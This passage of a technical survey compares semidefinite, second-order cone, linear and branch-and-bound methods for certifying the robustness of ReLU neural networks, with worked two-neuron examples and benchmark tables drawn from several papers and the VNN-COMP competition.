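1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output z by a linear function of its pre-activation s. If z has a negative coefficient, use the upper edge of the triangle. Otherwise use αs, where α is a slope between 0 and 1.
3. Substitute s = Wh + b, which gives a linear function of the previous layer, and repeat until only the input remains.
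4. Minimise the resulting function g·x + h over the allowed inputs. For a Euclidean ball, the minimum is g·x̄ + h − ε|g|.

The last step uses the ball itself, but step 2 uses separate limits for each neuron when it replaces the outputs, so the linear function must hold on a whole box of pre-activations. If the true set is an n-dimensional ball, the corners of the smallest box around it are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

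The two-neuron network with inputs in the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 shows the effect. Since ReLU(s) = (s + |s|)/2, the sum z₁ + z₂ equals x₁ + (|s₁| + |s₂|)/2. Each pre-activation ranges from −√2 to √2. If they are bounded separately, |s₁| + |s₂| can reach 2√2, which gives a bound of 1 + √2, or about 2.414. But the disc constraint also implies that s₁² + s₂² ≤ 2, which limits |s₁| + |s₂| to 2 and gives the true maximum, 2.

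### SDP-CROWN: one extra number per layer

SDP-CROWN builds this kind of limit into bound propagation. Suppose a layer's pre-activations s lie in a ball with centre ŝ and radius ρ, and c holds the coefficients of the layer's outputs. Chiu and colleagues prove that for any slopes g and any λ > 0,

c·ReLU(s) ≥ g·s − ½(λ(ρ² − |ŝ|²) + |φ|²/λ),

where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λŝᵢ, gᵢ + λŝᵢ, 0).

The formula is derived from the semidefinite relaxation, but it also follows directly from weak duality. With the penalty ½λ(|s − ŝ|² − ρ²) added to c·ReLU(s) − g·s, the minimum over all s splits into a small problem for each neuron, and neuron i contributes −φᵢ²/(2λ). The neurons are still linked by the shared multiplier λ, which is the layer's one extra parameter. In the disc example, c = (−1, −1), g = (−½, −½), ŝ = 0 and ρ² = 2. The best multiplier is λ = ½, which gives the offset −1 and hence the bound of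 2.

SDP-CROWN takes the slopes from α-CROWN, a version of bound propagation that optimises them by gradient steps, and optimises λ in the same way.

When the ball is centred at zero, the best offset is −ρ times the 2-norm of the vector min(c − g, g, 0). Ordinary bound propagation with the same slopes gives −ρ times its 1-norm. The 1-norm of a vector with n entries is at most √n times its 2-norm, so the new offset is up to √n times smaller. The full factor applies when all the entries are equal, and there is no gain when only one differs from zero. (Chiu and colleagues write "at least" √n in their discussion of the experiments, but their proof gives "at most".)

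They also prove that this offset is exact for one ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, meaning that no larger offset is valid for the same slopes. The condition on the centre is restrictive because the reference input must give every neuron a pre-activation of zero. Away from zero, the formula can be looser than the triangle. For the neuron with an input between −1 and 2, the formula and the full semidefinite program both give an upper bound of 0.708 on z − 2x/3, while the triangle gives 0.667. An extended version uses the ball and the box together. With the same slopes and limits, it is never looser than ordinary bound propagation, because letting λ go to zero recovers the offset from bound propagation.

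The method also needs a ball for every layer. The first has radius ε‖W₁‖, where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so each later layer multiplies the radius by the norm of its weight matrix. Each ball's centre must be the network's pre-activations at the reference input. The formula in the paper's appendix instead multiplies the weight matrices without applying the ReLUs in between, so the resulting ball can exclude every true value when neurons are off at the reference input.

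### Results on networks with up to 65,000 neurons

Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on 200 images per network. They had retrained all the networks so that a small change to the input could not produce a larger change in the output, measured in the 2-norm. This makes the propagated balls fairly tight but reduces accuracy. The smallest network classified only 79% of handwritten digits correctly. The simplest baseline multiplies the layers' spectral norms to get a Lipschitz constant. The table shows the share of all images that each method certified for five of the nine networks.

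| Network | Neurons | Survived the attack | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | Product of norms | LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 994 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 1.5% | 29% | 30.5% |
| ConvSmall, digits | 5,598 | 84.5% | 81.5% (12 s) | 0% | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| ConvLarge, digits | 48,858 | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% | 77% | too slow |
| CNN-B, photographs | 15,876 | 59.5% | 49.5% (16 s) | 0% | 33% | too slow |
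| ConvLarge, photographs | 65,546 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 2.5% | 47.5% | too slow |

On the largest network, α-CROWN took 47 seconds per image, and adding branch and bound to the linear bounds raised the share certified from 2.5% to only 6%. The product of norms is a stronger baseline because training kept this product small. It took about a second in total, but SDP-CROWN certified between 2.5 and 16.5 percentage points more than this baseline across the nine networks.

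The one direct comparison doesn't support Chiu and colleagues' claim that SDP-CROWN's tightness approaches that of full semidefinite methods. On the MLP, the low-rank solver of Chiu and Zhang certified 53% of images in about 18 minutes each, against 32.5% for SDP-CROWN. However, the 2026 successor paper reports an attack that failed on only 50.5% of images, on what appears to be the same network at the same radius. Either the test images differ or some of the 53% are false certificates.

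### When a ball fits badly

A weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. For the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5), the unit disc becomes an ellipse with half-axes of about 1.62 and 0.62. The smallest ball that encloses this ellipse is 2.6 times too wide in the narrow direction. This excess can build up from layer to layer, and in ordinary networks the balls can become too large to be useful.

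The successor, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the exact relation s = Wx + b between a layer's inputs and its pre-activations. It also gives each neuron its own multiplier and optimises the slopes freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN. With centres at zero and |x| ≤ ρ, the offset then needs a number σ such that

λ₁s₁² + … + λₘsₘ² ≤ σρ²

for every possible x. The best σ is the largest eigenvalue of WᵀΛW, where Λ has the multipliers on its diagonal. Optimising over this eigenvalue would bring back a semidefinite constraint with a row for every neuron in the previous layer. The original method in effect uses ‖W‖² times the largest multiplier, which ignores the matrix's directions. Chiu and colleagues instead add each row's diagonal entry to the absolute values of its other entries and take the largest total. By Gershgorin's theorem, no eigenvalue exceeds this total, and rescaling the rows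 and columns can tighten it. In a convolutional layer most entries are zero, so a GPU can compute the totals quickly.

They tested this on networks trained without any limit on the Lipschitz constant:

| Images | Training | Radius | Survived the attack | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | ordinary | 0.15 | 98% | 42% (8 s) | 69% (10 s) |
| Digits | against attacks | 0.25 | 98.5% | 33% (8 s) | 90.5% (4 s) |
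| Photographs | ordinary | 8/255 | 75.5% | 34.5% (7 s) | 51.5% (21 s) |
| Photographs | against attacks | 32/255 | 63.5% | 9% (8 s) | 39.5% (25 s) |

The product of norms certified no images on any of these networks. The new method gained 2 to 11.5 percentage points on the nine networks from the earlier paper, where the balls already fitted well. Using it inside branch and bound raised the figure in the last row from 39.5% to 49%.

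### Infinity-norm sets

Most verification benchmarks allow a box of inputs, which SDP-CROWN can handle only by enclosing the box in a ball. The resulting bound can still be useful. In the two-neuron example, the square of inputs fits in a disc of radius √2, so the pre-activations lie in a disc of radius 2. The offset is then √2, and z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + √2 gives the bound 2.414 on the square, the same as the full semidefinite program. The proof of the √d advantage over the linear program for random weights also used only a ball around the inputs.

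The gain depends on the weights mixing the inputs. If each neuron has its own input, the pre-activations form a box, and enclosing that box in a ball gains nothing. The ball is also large, since changing 784 pixels by up to 0.1 each requires a radius of 2.8, nearly three times the largest in either paper's main experiments. The affine-image version can use the box itself, and its theory covers every p-norm from 1 to infinity, but the main experiments all use the 2-norm. It is therefore unknown how much either method helps on infinity-norm benchmarks.

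### Selected products and two-by-two blocks

Another approach starts from the linear program and adds a few entries of the lifted matrix. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, tested it on infinity-norm queries. Brown and colleagues call a relaxation second-order if its variables stand for products of neuron values, and here only selected products get a variable. The program has four parts:

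1. The triangle relaxation of every unstable neuron.
2. A variable w for each selected product ab, with the McCormick envelope. This is the set of four inequalities that come from multiplying the limits on a by the limits on b. Lan and colleagues' product cuts use three of them.
3. Variables A and B for the squares a² and b², with A ≥ a², B ≥ b² and w² ≤ AB.
4. The ReLU's product equation, z² = w₁·(x₁z) + w₂·(x₂z) + …, where w₁, w₂, … are the neuron's weights. Products without a variable go into a remainder, which interval arithmetic bounds.

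The condition w² ≤ AB, with A and B non-negative, means that the matrix with rows (A, w) and (w, B) is positive semidefinite. It is also equivalent to

|(2w, A − B)| ≤ A + B.

A constraint of this form, which bounds the length of a vector by a linear expression, is a second-order cone constraint. Interior-point solvers handle many small constraints of this kind far faster than one large semidefinite constraint.

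The relaxation is sound because a true execution satisfies every constraint when each new variable equals the product it stands for. With the pre-activation bounds fixed, adding products never loosens the bound. The bound lies between those of the linear and semidefinite programs if all three use the same pre-activation bounds and the semidefinite program includes the same linear constraints. The plain semidefinite program lacks the triangle's upper edge, so this ordering doesn't always hold for it.

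In the two-neuron example, the linear program reaches 3 at x = (1, 0) with z₁ = z₂ = 1.5. At that point, the McCormick envelopes force x₁z₁ to be 1.5 and limit x₂z₁ to at most 0.5. The product equation then limits z₁² to at most 2, but 1.5² is 2.25, so the point is infeasible once these constraints are added. With every product included, the bound is 2√2, or about 2.828. The full semidefinite program gives 2.414 because it constrains all the variables together. A matrix can fail to be positive semidefinite even when all its small blocks are. For example, a 3 × 3 matrix with ones on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else has only positive semidefinite 2 × 2 blocks, but the whole matrix has an eigenvalue of −1. It is not positive semidefinite because three vectors cannot each point in the opposite direction to the other two.

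Maleki and colleagues use at most 32 products of two variables per hidden layer: 16 multiply a variable in the layer by one in the previous layer, 8 multiply two variables in the layer, and 8 multiply two in the previous layer. They choose the products separately for each image and rival class, favouring variables with wide ranges and a strong influence on the margin. A network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 500 neurons has 823,686 products of two different variables, of which the program keeps at most 32.

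### The result on one hidden layer

They tested the relaxation on a digit classifier of this size that, like one of the networks in the 2018 experiment, was trained to keep a gradient bound small. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1.

| Method | Certified | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 12.31% | not reported |
| Second-order cones | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| Semidefinite program | 86.15% | 328.98 |

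The cone program took about 19 seconds per image, roughly a thousandth of the semidefinite program's time, and certified about three-fifths as many images. The percentages are all multiples of 1/65, so the test set probably had 65 images.

The gain over the linear program may be smaller than it appears in the table. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, certified 42% with a linear program on a network with the same name and description, and Dathathri and colleagues certified 39.5% on the gradient-bound network from 2018. The baseline in the table seems to be a fast dual bound, which can be looser than the linear program's true optimum, while the cone program includes the full triangle relaxation and is solved accurately. Running the cone program without products would isolate how much of the gain comes from them, but Maleki and colleagues do not report such a run.

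The same uncertainty applies to the convolutional networks, where the gains were larger. The share of certified images rose from 0% to 86.67% on digits at a radius of 0.01, and from 2% to 41.02% on small photographs at a radius of 0.001.

The semidefinite program also took unusually long. Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per image in 2018, and LayerSDP took under an hour on the gradient-bound network. Maleki and Adibi report the same 328.98 minutes, and about 35 minutes per rival class. But one of their tables lists 31 to 38 seconds per class for a single image, so one of these units must be wrong.

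### Cascades

Maleki and Adibi run a linear program first, then run the semidefinite program, which takes more computation, only on the images left undecided. This cascade certifies exactly the images that at least one of the two verifiers would certify on its own.

Let T₁ and T₂ be the average times of the two verifiers and p the share of images that the first one certifies. The average time per image is then

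T₁ + (1 − p)T₂.

With p = 0.42, T₂ = 328.98 minutes and a negligible T₁, this gives 190.8 minutes, a saving of 42%. On a network trained for the linear relaxation, p was 0.82, so the saving was 82%. The cascade times that Maleki and Adibi report match this formula to within rounding. They probably didn't time the cascades but calculated these figures from the averages, assuming that undecided images take no longer than others.

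They also split the semidefinite program into stages, leaving out some constraints at first, and the program remains sound without them. On one image, the program without z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s certified eight of the nine rival classes. For the ninth, the upper bound on the rival's score minus the correct class's score was 0.036. The full program lowered it to −0.179, which certified that class too. A faster variant skips stages and constraints that made little difference in trial runs. It cut the time for the semidefinite program alone from 329 to 192 minutes.

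An image-level cascade still repeats work, because one undecided class sends all nine to the semidefinite program. Maleki and colleagues' method CORE applies the cascade to each rival class separately. It tries the linear program, then the cone program, then the semidefinite program, and moves to the next class as soon as one of them succeeds. If the last one fails on any class, CORE stops and leaves the image undecided. All the methods in this table certified 86.15% of images:

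| Method | What moves to the next stage | Minutes per image | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program alone | – | 328.98 | – |
| Linear, then faster semidefinite | images | 168.33 | 48.83% |
| Cones, then faster semidefinite | images | 91.86 | 72.08% |
| CORE | classes | 70.61 | 78.54% |
| CORE with faster semidefinite | classes | 45.06 | 86.30% |

The cone program is useful even though it certifies far fewer images than the semidefinite program. Using it as the first stage instead of the linear program nearly halves the time. Each semidefinite program takes about 37 minutes per class, so CORE's 70.61 minutes per image is roughly the time needed to solve two of them instead of nine. Some of this saving comes from stopping at the first undecided class, which would also speed up the semidefinite program on its own.

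A cascade is guaranteed to certify at least as many images as the verifier it runs last. If that verifier is the faster variant, the cascade could certify fewer images than the full program would. A cascade can also certify more images than its last verifier. In one test by Maleki and Adibi, the linear program certified 14% of images, the semidefinite program 22% and the cascade 36%, so the two programs certified entirely different images. Maleki and Adibi attribute this to the semidefinite solver failing to converge on some images.

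A cascade stops at the first certificate it finds, so it is sound only if every verifier in it is sound. If a rounding error in the fast first stage produces a false certificate, no later stage checks it. A cascade that ends with a complete verifier decides every query, given enough time, even if the earlier verifiers are incomplete.

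## Comparison with SMT, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound

A cascade decides every query only if it ends with a complete verifier. The complete verifiers in common use split on the phases of the ReLUs and handle each case with linear constraints rather than by solving semidefinite programs. SMT solvers, mixed-integer solvers and GPU-based branch and bound differ mainly in when they split and how they compute bounds.

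### SMT solvers split late

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a search over yes-or-no choices with a solver for one kind of constraint, here linear inequalities over the real numbers. To check a property, it looks for a solution that satisfies both the constraints and the negation of the property. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds.

Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, can check whether a neuron z = ReLU(s) with s between −1 and 1 can reach z = 1.5. It starts by treating s and z as separate variables that only have to satisfy linear constraints such as z ≥ 0. The simplex method might return s = 0 and z = 1.5, which violates the ReLU. Reluplex then changes one of the two values to satisfy the ReLU. This may violate a linear constraint, which the simplex method then repairs. If the same neuron keeps violating its ReLU, Reluplex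 splits it into two cases, z = s with s ≥ 0 and z = 0 with s ≤ 0. The largest z is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so z cannot reach 1.5.

Splitting late saves work because many neurons never need a split. The method is complete because there are finitely many phase patterns, and each one leaves a linear problem that the simplex method can decide. Its running time depends mostly on the number of splits, since each split can double the number of cases. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, therefore tightens the bounds on all neurons between splits, which fixes some phases without splitting.

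*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) includes NeuralSAT, a newer solver in this tradition. NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a standard technique in SAT solvers. If a combination of phases is impossible, the solver records a rule against it and skips every later case that contains it.

### One binary variable per unstable neuron

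A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1. With pre-activation bounds l and u, the constraints are

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ ua, z ≤ s − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes z ≤ s, so z = s. If a = 0, the third becomes z ≤ 0, so z = 0. The encoding is exact as long as l and u are correct. A general solver such as Gurobi first lets every a take any value from 0 to 1 and solves the resulting linear program. If some a comes out as a fraction, the solver splits the problem into one subproblem with a = 0 and another with a = 1. The search is complete because the binary variables have finitely many settings.

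The first linear program is the triangle relaxation. As a grows, the limit ua rises and the limit s − l(1 − a) falls. They meet at a = (s − l)/(u − l), where both equal u(s − l)/(u − l), the upper edge of the triangle.

Loose pre-activation bounds leave the encoding exact but weaken this relaxation. In the two-neuron network, where z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the bounds −2 and 2 limit z₁ + z₂ to 3, while −10 and 10 would limit it only to 11. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a convolutional digit classifier trained for a linear relaxation, with pixel changes of up to 0.1. The solver took 0.08 seconds per image and explored 1.9 nodes on average when they computed the bounds only over the allowed inputs, compared with 56 seconds and 650 nodes when they computed them over all possible images.

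The verifier first computes bounds with interval arithmetic, then solves linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still undecided. This cut the total time per image from 7.8 to 3.5 seconds. The verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the nearest misclassified input. It handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, which is possible because most of the ReLUs are stable on a small input set. For one digit classifier, it found counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none. In the test that averaged 1.9 branch-and-bound nodes, the median was zero, so at least half of the images needed no search.

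### Branch and bound on GPUs

The verifier α,β-CROWN replaces the linear programs with bound propagation, which a GPU can run on thousands of subproblems at once. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) use the same calculation to find candidate counterexamples. For each subproblem, bound propagation gives a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the inputs. This bound is smallest at the corner of the input box where each input is at its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and at its upper limit if it is negative. If the minimum is not positive, their version runs the network on that corner and splits another unstable neuron only if the corner is not a counterexample.

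In α,β-CROWN, the α values are the adjustable slopes of the lower lines that replace the ReLUs, and the β values are adjustable multipliers for the splits. If a split makes z = ReLU(x) active, then x ≥ 0 and z = x. With x initially bounded between −1 and 1, bound propagation alone would still give z a minimum of −1 instead of 0. Subtracting the penalty βx changes this bound to −|1 − β|, which is 0 at β = 1. The GPU improves all the α and β values by gradient steps, and the bound is valid whenever it stops. The search is complete because it can split every unstable neuron, although an exact tie between the true minimum and the verification threshold can remain unresolved if the multipliers converge only in the limit.

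The number of subproblems determines most of the running time, so the order of the splits matters. A neuron with a narrower input range can be the better one to split if it contributes more to the relaxation error. In an example from Li and colleagues, one neuron's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4. If the relaxed solution has inputs of 8 and 0 for these neurons, the upper edge of the triangle exceeds the true output by 1 for the first neuron and by 2 for the second.

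Calling an accurate solver at every node would slow this search greatly. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) tried using Gurobi to tighten neuron bounds inside branch and bound. Even when capped at ten simplex iterations, Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round, while their own GPU routine took 0.0028 seconds and was about as accurate. An interior-point solver for semidefinite programs would be even slower.

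### Many cheap nodes or a few expensive ones

In the two-neuron network, one semidefinite program proves that z₁ + z₂ stays below 2.5, since it gives an upper bound of 2.414. Proving the same property with linear bounds requires splitting on both neurons, which takes five linear programs and produces three final cases.

Which approach is faster depends on how many linear bounds a verifier can compute in the time it takes to solve one semidefinite program. For a classifier with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, LayerSDP takes 1,034 seconds per image, or about 115 seconds per rival class. On a task that required proving the stability of a quadrotor controller, Zhou and colleagues processed 1.1 billion subproblems in about 22 hours, or roughly 14,000 per second. At that rate, a verifier could process 1.6 million subproblems in 115 seconds, about as many as in a full tree with 20 levels of splits.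 The rate would be lower on an image classifier, which has many more inputs. But even at a hundredth of that rate, the semidefinite program has to replace a tree with about 13 levels to break even.

The count of three cases also assumes that the linear method has no way to tighten its bounds except splitting. Zhou and colleagues use the linear bounds to cut away inputs that cannot be counterexamples, which they call clipping. In the example, the triangles give z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, so a counterexample with z₁ + z₂ ≥ 2.5 would need x₁ ≥ 0.5. On this smaller box both pre-activations lie between −0.5 and 2. The upper edges of the new triangles are z ≤ 0.8s + 0.4, and adding them gives

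z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This proves the property with two rounds of linear bounds and no splits. Repeating the step proves any limit above 2 in this network, while the semidefinite program cannot prove a limit below 2.414 without further cuts or splits.

Clipping is rarely so effective on larger networks, but it can still shrink the branch-and-bound tree substantially. On a controller stability benchmark, it reduced the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million. On the quadrotor task, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish in three days.

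### Seven networks, compared in 2023

Lan and colleagues compared their semidefinite branch and bound, which splits along eigenvector directions, with two linear branch-and-bound verifiers, β-CROWN and OVAL. They used the first 100 test images for each of seven networks. The tables give the number of images verified and the average time per image. The first three rows show results for the networks from the 2018 experiment, and the last network classifies small photographs.

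| Network | Survived the attack | SDP branch and bound | β-CROWN | OVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against attacks | 94 | 92 (2,161 s) | 88 (8 s) | 11 (1.8 s) |
| Trained for the linear relaxation | 80 | 80 (284 s) | 80 (0.1 s) | 20 (0.1 s) |
| Trained for the gradient bound | 84 | 84 (6,800 s) | 76 (65 s) | 18 (21 s) |
| 5 hidden layers of 100 | 91 | 80 (1,379 s) | 78 (238 s) | not run |
| 8 hidden layers of 100 | 86 | 47 (625 s) | 69 (461 s) | not run |
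| 5 hidden layers of 200 | 96 | 93 (3,875 s) | 84 (190 s) | not run |
| 2 hidden layers of 20, photographs | 20 | 18 (5,315 s) | 17 (0.3 s) | not run |

The comparison also includes new or quoted results for methods that compute one bound without a search. One of these is PRIMA, a linear method that bounds small groups of neurons together.

| Network | LayerSDP | Plain SDP | SDP-FO | Linear program | PRIMA |
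|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against attacks | 91 (2,036 s) | 82 (12,079 s) | 84 (17,230 s) | 7 (2 s) | – |
| Trained for the linear relaxation | 80 (260 s) | 80 (50,733 s) | 78 (21,669 s) | 78 (0.5 s) | – |
| Trained for the gradient bound | 84 (6,643 s) | 80 (43,156 s) | 64 (22,871 s) | 6 (7 s) | – |
| 5 hidden layers of 100 | 75 (1,034 s) | 52 (6,760 s) | 0 | 0 (2.8 s) | 51 |
| 8 hidden layers of 100 | 35 (446 s) | 22 (2,148 s) | 0 | 1 (4.4 s) | 42.8 |
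| 5 hidden layers of 200 | 92 (3,180 s) | 76 (25,850 s) | 0 | 3 (6.3 s) | 69 |
| 2 hidden layers of 20, photographs | 17 (3,663 s) | 16 (7,804 s) | 0 | 0 (0.3 s) | – |

(The times for SDP-FO are estimates from three images, and the PRIMA figures are percentages of 1,000 images.)

The semidefinite search verified more images than β-CROWN on five of the seven networks, the same number on one and fewer on one. The totals are almost equal, 494 images against 492, because the semidefinite search verified 22 fewer images on the network with eight hidden layers. It took longer on every network, from 1.4 times as long on that network to almost 18,000 times as long on the small one for photographs. Its largest gains were nine images on the network with five layers of 200, where it took about 20 times as long per image, and eight on the network trained for the gradient bound, where it took about 100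 times as long.

The comparison has several weaknesses. β-CROWN is complete, so it leaves an image undecided only when it runs out of time or memory, but Lan and colleagues do not state a time limit for any method. On the network trained for the gradient bound, β-CROWN averaged 65 seconds per image, and it is unknown how many of the eight missing images it would have verified in 6,800 seconds. The methods also ran on different hardware. β-CROWN used an RTX 3090 graphics card, while MOSEK solved the semidefinite programs on a 32-core processor. The semidefinite times include only MOSEK's running time, not the time spent preparing the programs.

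Both β-CROWN and the semidefinite methods have improved since these results. The table uses the 2021 version of β-CROWN, which lacks the cutting planes and clipping that its developers added later. With Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio's product cuts, LayerSDP verified 90 images on the network with five layers of 100 neurons, well above β-CROWN's 78.

### What linear constraints on several neurons recover

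The semidefinite program owes its tightness to coupling neurons, but linear constraints can couple neurons too. In the two-neuron network, adding the upper edges of the two triangles gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2. The stronger inequality

z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 1

also holds for every execution. To check it, look at z₁ + z₂ − x₁ in each phase pattern. It equals x₁ if both neurons are on, x₂ if only the first is on, −x₂ if only the second is on, and −x₁ if both are off. None of these exceeds 1. Adding this one inequality to the linear program lowers its bound from 3 to the true maximum of 2, which beats the semidefinite bound of 2.414.

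Such inequalities are hard to find in a large network. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, build inequalities of this form in Marabou by adding or subtracting the triangle edges of a few neurons and computing a tighter constant from the phase patterns of those neurons. A group of d neurons has 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 sign combinations that include at least two neurons, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. Shmuel and Katz therefore choose only two or three neurons at a time, using a heuristic adapted from branching.

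With a time limit of 235 minutes, the standard version of Marabou solved 202 of 344 robustness queries for digit classifiers with various activation functions. The version with the new bounds solved 301. On a network with eight layers of 100 leaky ReLUs, the number solved rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. A version that generated inequalities for nearly all neurons solved only 94 of the 344 queries, because it spent too long computing them. The new bounds also slowed Marabou down on many queries that it could already solve quickly.

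In the 2023 comparison, PRIMA's linear constraints on groups of neurons recovered much of the semidefinite program's advantage over the linear program on one network, and verified more images than the semidefinite program on another. On the network with five layers of 100 neurons, the linear program verified no images, PRIMA verified 51% and the semidefinite program, LayerSDP, verified 75%. On the network with eight layers, PRIMA verified 42.8% and LayerSDP 35%.

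A verifier can also produce cuts during its search. Let a₁ and a₂ be the binary phase variables of two neurons, and suppose the verifier has proved the property for every input that turns both on. Any remaining counterexample must then satisfy a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. This inequality excludes true executions, but only ones already known to satisfy the property, so the proof remains sound. It is the linear counterpart of the rules that NeuralSAT learns. BICCOS, a part of α,β-CROWN, infers such cuts from closed branches. An earlier component, GCP-CROWN, takes its cuts from a mixed-integer solver.

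Zhou and colleagues tested these additions on convolutional networks that Dathathri and colleagues introduced with SDP-FO in 2020. Their tables omit the seven networks from the 2023 comparison, but two of the networks they include allow a fairly direct comparison with a semidefinite method. Both networks classify small photographs, and each pixel can change by up to 2/255.

| Network | Survived the attack | SDP-FO, 2020 | β-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping |
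|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A | 50% | 39.6% | 45.5% (5.3 s) | 48.5% (3.9 s) | 48.5% (3.1 s) |
| CNN-B | 65% | 32.8% | 47% (8.3 s) | 51% (10.8 s) | 51.5% (7.7 s) |

The test images were not the same, since 53% and 64% survived the attack in the 2020 experiment. This difference is too small to explain why the linear method verified almost 19 percentage points more on CNN-B. The linear method's times are averages over verified images only, but SDP-FO took up to three hours for a single problem. On CNN-A, only 1.5% of images remain undecided. These networks had been the main evidence that semidefinite programs could verify convolutional networks where linear bounds failed, but linear bounds with cuts and a search now do better on them.

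The additions improved on β-CROWN by 3 to 6 percentage points on most of these convolutional networks. The semidefinite method led on five of the seven networks of 2023. A similar gain there would remove its lead on three of the five, but not on the other two, where it led by eight and nine images.

### The competition in 2025 and 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs all verifiers on machines of equal cost. α,β-CROWN won in 2025, with clipping included, and again in 2026. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. The organisers then rescaled the scores on each benchmark to give the best tool 100, so the highest possible total was 2,400. The table shows the top four of the 13 tools and a simple baseline.

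| Tool | Method | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | branch and bound over bound propagation | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | mixture, including GPU branch and bound | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | symmetric enclosing sets, with splitting | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT with clause learning | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | attack, then bound propagation without splitting | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

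The winner decided 94% of the queries. The baseline found most of the counterexamples but only about a quarter of the proofs, so splitting matters mainly for proofs. The methods have partly merged. α,β-CROWN computes bounds itself and then passes smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver, and NeuralSAT runs on a GPU. Wehbe and Bak created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

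Running times for the 186 queries on the collision-avoidance networks originally ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

None of the 13 tool descriptions in the report by Ladner and colleagues mentions solving semidefinite programs. The rules partly explain this, since most robustness benchmarks use boxes of inputs, where linear bounds work best, and many have time limits of 100 seconds or less. LayerSDP needs several minutes per image even for small digit classifiers. Some benchmarks would be small enough for semidefinite programming, however. One consists of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and two classes, so the matrix has only 159 rows and each query needs one program.

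The competition also shows that fast verifiers make mistakes. The organisers counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT. They penalise a tool based on another tool's counterexample only if the input satisfies the specification exactly and the network's output violates the property without any tolerance. They have no comparable check for proofs, but their long-term goal is to have proofs that a separate program can check. A corrected semidefinite certificate could serve as such a proof.

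### Where semidefinite bounds are ahead

Semidefinite methods have their clearest advantage when the allowed inputs form a Euclidean ball. Bound propagation treats each neuron's range separately and loses the shape of the ball. Chiu and colleagues note that cuts and splitting help at small radii but become less effective as the radius grows, because more neurons become unstable. On networks trained without a limit on the Lipschitz constant, their affine-image version of SDP-CROWN verified up to 57.5 percentage points more images than earlier methods, and up to 63.5 points more with branch and bound. This method derives its formulas from the semidefinite relaxation but doesn't solve a semidefinite program for each image, so the result is better evidence for semidefinite relaxations than for semidefinite solvers. On small networks, a full solver can still be worth the time, as Chiu and Zhang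 showed with their low-rank method.

Mixed-integer solvers can also handle the 2-norm. Tjeng and colleagues point out that the distance can go into the objective without extra integer variables. But the solver still uses the triangle relaxation for each ReLU, so it has to compensate for the looseness by splitting.

The case for using semidefinite programming on quadratic properties is weaker than it first appears, because linear verifiers can handle them too. A semidefinite program accepts a quadratic objective directly and bounds all its products together, whereas a linear verifier can treat the quadratic expression as extra layers of the network and bound each product above and below by linear functions. One benchmark in the competition adds such layers, which compute quadratic and trigonometric functions, to networks that predict flows in a power grid, and α,β-CROWN accepts it. Until 2026,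 the competition's specification language could not express nonlinear properties separately from the network. The new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, can, which would allow a direct test of the two approaches.

The original argument for semidefinite programs was that simple linear bounds are useless on networks not trained for certification. The 2023 table still supports this on the adversarially trained digit classifier, where the semidefinite search verified 92 images and β-CROWN verified 88. The results on CNN-A and CNN-B favor β-CROWN. The semidefinite method's advantage at the root of the search does not last if the linear method can split and add cuts quickly enough.

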